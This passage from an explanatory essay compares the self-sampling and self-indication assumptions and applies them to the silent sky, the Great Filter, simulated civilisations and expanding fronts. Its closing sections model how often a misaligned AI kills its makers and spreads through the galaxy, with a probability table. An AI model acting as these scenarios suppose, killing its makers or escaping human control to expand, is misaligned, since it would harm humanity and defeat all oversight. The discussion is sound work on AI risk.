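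Kent is right that our late arrival is not evidence about probes that kill and move on, but it is evidence about probes that stay. A converter that turns a region's stars and gas into machinery leaves nothing to form new planets from, and Hanson and colleagues' grabby civilisations keep newcomers out by definition. The limit is loose, since an average gap of three billion years would pass the 95 per cent test. It would be tighter for spreading fronts, because the number of places from which one could have reached us grows with time. Jordi Miralda-Escudé made this point to Tegmark and Bostrom about a different catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light.

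### Two rules for reasoning from our existence

People disagree about what we can infer from our existence, as well as from the date of our arrival. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), each of us should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in our reference class, which is the set of observers we might, for the purposes of the argument, have turned out to be. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist.

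A coin toss shows the difference. If the coin lands heads, one person wakes up in room 1. If it lands tails, ten people wake up in rooms 1 to 10. You wake up knowing all this, but you can't see your room number.

| Rule | Chance of tails when you wake | Chance of tails once you learn you are in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| SIA | 10/11 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, waking up gives you no evidence about the coin, because somebody was sure to wake up either way. Learning that you are in room 1 then favours heads by ten to one, because everyone is in room 1 after heads but only one person in ten is after tails. Under SIA, waking up already favours tails by ten to one, because tails creates ten times as many people you could be. Learning that you are in room 1 exactly cancels this.

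Someone who follows the self-indication assumption (SIA) could choose between two theories of physics without doing an experiment, just because one implies a trillion times as many observers. Critics call this person the presumptuous philosopher. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) avoids this problem but requires a choice of reference class, and different choices can lead to different answers.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a method close to SSA. They imagine a reasoner called Alice who knows only that she exists, and ask what she can infer about *x*, the chance that observers arise at any one habitable site. If there are *M* sites, the weight her existence gives to each value of *x* is proportional to

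1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*M*</sup>

This is the chance that anyone exists at all. With a million sites, it counts heavily against values of *x* far below one in a million but barely distinguishes among values well above that, so Alice learns little about how common life is. If she used the chance that somebody with her exact memories exists, that chance would keep growing in proportion to *x*, much as the weight does under SIA. With a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, she would become 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one site in a thousand, even if she had spent her whole life in a cell. Brewer and colleagues reject this as the presumptuous philosopher's mistake.

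They also argue that the choice of reference class does no harm as long as the class is large enough for the question. For example, someone born in Wales has some evidence about the share of British people who are Welsh, but only if the class includes people from the rest of Britain. They support this with informal arguments and leave a full theory for later work.

### How full the universe is likely to be

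Kipping applied both rules to his model of spreading fronts. Under SSA, he found that our existence gives little information about *f*, the share of galaxies that fronts have filled. A very large universe would contain some empty regions even if fronts had filled 99.9 per cent of it, and, as in the selection objection, all observers like us would be in those regions.

Discounting the silent sky because a probe's arrival would have prevented us assumes that filled regions contain no observers in our reference class. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* asked why, if civilisations that fill space produce many observers, we are not among them. Suppose the universe is half full, and filled regions hold a thousand times as many observers as empty ones of the same size. Only about one observer in a thousand would then be in an empty region. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA),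 our being in one would be strong evidence against a half-full universe. If an AI's machines fill those regions, the result depends on whether the machines count as observers.

Under SIA, Kipping weights each launch rate λ by the number of observers who would exist outside the filled regions. He assumes that the rate at which observers arise is proportional to λ. The empty share is e<sup>−*k*λ</sup>, where *k* depends on the fronts' speed and start time, so the weight is proportional to

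λe<sup>−*k*λ</sup>

The weight peaks at an intermediate launch rate, because few civilisations arise when the rate is low and fronts leave them little room when it is high. Setting the derivative of the weight to zero puts the peak at *k*λ = 1, where the filled share is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

The arithmetic is correct, but 0.63 is only the value of *f* at which the weight peaks, and a forecast also requires a prior for λ. If λ is equally likely to have any order of magnitude over a wide range, every value of *f* between 0 and 1 is equally likely after weighting. If all values of λ are equally likely instead, the average value of *f* after weighting is 0.75. Neither prior singles out 0.63, though both make a nearly empty universe less likely than one might have thought.

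The result also depends on the assumption that launches and observers rise and fall together. This is reasonable if the main uncertainty is how often civilisations arise, since twice as many civilisations would mean twice as many launches. But λ is really the product of *h*, the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, and *g*, the fraction of them from which a front eventually spreads, whether they or their AIs launch it. The weight is then

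*h*e<sup>−*khg*</sup>

If we knew *h* but not *g*, the weight would be greatest at *g* = 0, where no civilisation had filled any space. SIA would favour a universe in which civilisations are common but none expands.

### Grace's argument for a late filter

In March 2010, Katja Grace similarly concluded that, under SIA, the Great Filter is mostly ahead of us. The silence shows that few civilisations have both reached our stage and gone on to expand. SIA makes it more likely that many have reached our stage, and therefore that very few of those go on to expand.

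In *Very Bad News*, Hanson explained Grace's argument with three possible worlds of three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world and between life and intelligence in the second, so only one planet in each reaches our stage. In the third, the filter comes after our stage, so all three planets reach it. If the worlds start out equally likely, the third has a one in three chance of being ours. But it contains three of the five planets where we might be, so under SIA its probability rises to 60 per cent. Hanson wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of the danger to humanity and was far more eager to improve our refuges.

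*Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised an objection that its author later withdrew. The objection was that the number of other planets with civilisations seems irrelevant, because we know that we are on the Earth and no other planet nearby could contain people with our exact memories. But the filter's timing still matters when we know which planet we are on, because an early filter makes it less likely that the Earth would have a civilisation. Suppose an early filter lets life survive on one planet in four and a late filter lets it survive on all four. If we would exist whenever the Earth had life, we would have a one in four chance of existing under the early filter and would be certain to exist under the late one.

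Stuart Armstrong accepted Grace's argument at first, then objected that it ignored time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so SIA should favour worlds with many civilisations at our stage now, not at any time in history. These worlds need not have a late filter. Life might take billions of years to get started everywhere, then reach our stage on nearly every planet at once. Such a galaxy would be full of civilisations but still look empty, because none would have had time to expand.

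Grace replied that timing makes no difference if early-filter and late-filter worlds keep the same proportions of civilisations over time. If many species are at our stage now, many probably were in the past, and something has stopped them from spreading. Armstrong's alternative would need nearly all of them to reach our stage within about a million years of one another, the time a front moving at 0.1*c* takes to cross the galaxy. Hart thought this kind of coincidence implausible. Under SIA, however, a prior of one in a million isn't low enough to dismiss a world with a billion times as many observers.

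Armstrong also described a set of early-filter and late-filter worlds for which SIA left the odds unchanged. Grace answered that this worked only because he had let the early-filter worlds be larger. Among worlds of the same size, SIA still favours a late filter. Armstrong agreed that SIA probably raises the chance of disaster, but expected the effect to be small.

### Simulated civilisations

SIA counts everyone with experiences like ours, and some of them might live in computer simulations. A commenter on *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* noted that Carl Shulman and Bostrom had argued that this possibility changes Grace's conclusion. A civilisation that fills many galaxies could simulate far more civilisations at our stage than would arise naturally.

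Suppose a late filter allows a million civilisations to reach our stage for every one that an early filter allows. SIA then favours the late filter by a million to one. But if the single civilisation under the early filter expands and simulates a trillion others, whose inhabitants have experiences like ours, SIA favours the early filter by a million to one instead. We would then almost certainly be simulated, and the silent sky might be too. Our existence would no longer be evidence that most unsimulated civilisations fail.

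We can be simulated only if simulated people can be conscious and somebody would want to create them. Under SIA, even a small chance that both are true counts heavily, because there would be so many simulated observers. Grace's argument still holds if we assume that we are not simulated. If we are, we might never reach the stars anyway, because simulating one planet takes much less computing power than simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy, and whoever runs the simulation might stop it before we expand.

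### Slower ships and worse odds

Olson and Ord applied SIA to civilisations that spread between galaxies, assuming that *h*, the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, could have almost any order of magnitude. Multiplying that prior by the weight *h*e<sup>−*khg*</sup> and summing over all values of *h* leaves a factor of 1/(*kg*). Since *k* grows with the cube of the front's speed *v*, SIA divides the prior probability of each value of *g* by *g*, and that of each speed by *v*³, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

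For example, suppose two equally convincing experts disagree about the greatest practical speed, so you think 0.1*c* and 0.9*c* are equally likely. SIA favours the lower speed by 729 to one, because slower fronts fill the universe later and leave more room for civilisations like ours. That would make you 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed.

A search of the sky can reverse this shift. SIA favours slow fronts partly because it allows for many of them, and most slow fronts should be visible. A perfect search that found none would bring your odds on the speed back to even. A search that could detect only half of the visible fronts and found none would still lower your confidence in 0.1*c* to about 63 per cent. The effect of existing searches depends on how many fronts they could have detected, which Olson and Ord left open.

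No search affects the shift towards a low value of *g*. Olson and Ord found that only our own successful expansion would reverse it, and by then the danger would have passed. They treated the speed prediction as a test of the whole approach and expected Breakthrough Starshot to run into frustrating difficulties. Starshot has since paused for lack of money, which is weak evidence about the greatest speed that physics allows.

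In 2019 Lukas Finnveden applied decision theory to expanding civilisations, an approach that avoids having to choose between SSA and SIA. The method is to pick the choice that would turn out best if everyone in exactly the same position made it too. Someone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe then acts much like a believer in SIA, because a choice has more effect in worlds where more people make it. Someone who cares about the average acts more like a believer in SSA. For decisions about the very distant future, this approach can also cancel the pessimism about *g*. If our choices would affect that future only if we expanded, we have proportionately less chance to do good in worlds with a low *g*, which offsets the extra weight SIA gives those worlds.

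### How the rules change the verdict on AI

The fraction *g* includes expansion by AIs as well as by the species that built them. If *p* is again the chance that a civilisation ends in misaligned AI, and *q* and *r* are the chances that such an AI or a survivor expands, then

*g* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*

The table shows the probability that *p* is 0.9 rather than 0.1, given the silence and starting from even odds. As in the earlier example, *N*, the average number of civilisations that could have sent probes here by now, is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from 10<sup>−20</sup> to a million. The first results column uses the chance of silence, e<sup>−*Npq*</sup> with survivors included, and ignores the selection effect. The SSA column counts only observers at our stage outside the filled regions, and assumes that any front we could have noticed would have prevented us from existing.

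| Chance that a misaligned AI expands (*q*) | Chance that a survivor expands (*r*) | Ignoring the selection effect | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 49% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 51% | 50% | 83% |

Without SIA, the silence hardly changes the odds, since civilisations may simply be rare. SIA counts heavily against that explanation, so *g* has to explain more of the silence. In the top row, where only misaligned AIs expand, SIA makes AI takeovers look rare. It makes them look common in the bottom row, where misaligned AIs expand much less often than survivors would.

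SIA therefore gives us less reason to fear an AI that would kill us and fill the galaxy, which is why Grace argued that it makes AI less of a threat. But it gives us more reason to fear an unambitious AI, or one that kills its makers and then breaks down. This effect isn't limited to AI. Olson and Ord showed that if expansion requires overcoming several independent obstacles that every civilisation faces, SIA makes us more pessimistic about each of them. It would also make an engineered plague that nobody survives more probable.

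SSA leaves the odds unchanged only with the narrow reference class used in the table. With a wider class, it leads to a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that we should expect fewer people in the future because a long future would make our early place in history unusual. If expanding civilisations produce vastly more observers than planets like ours, we would also be unusual in worlds where expansion is common. As long as the civilisations' territories rarely meet, the number of those observers is proportional to *g*, and the shift away from such worlds is about as large as under SIA. But if AIs don't count as observers, an expanding AI adds no observers to the class. The top row would then stay at 50 per cent, while the bottom row would still shift towards AI takeovers being common.
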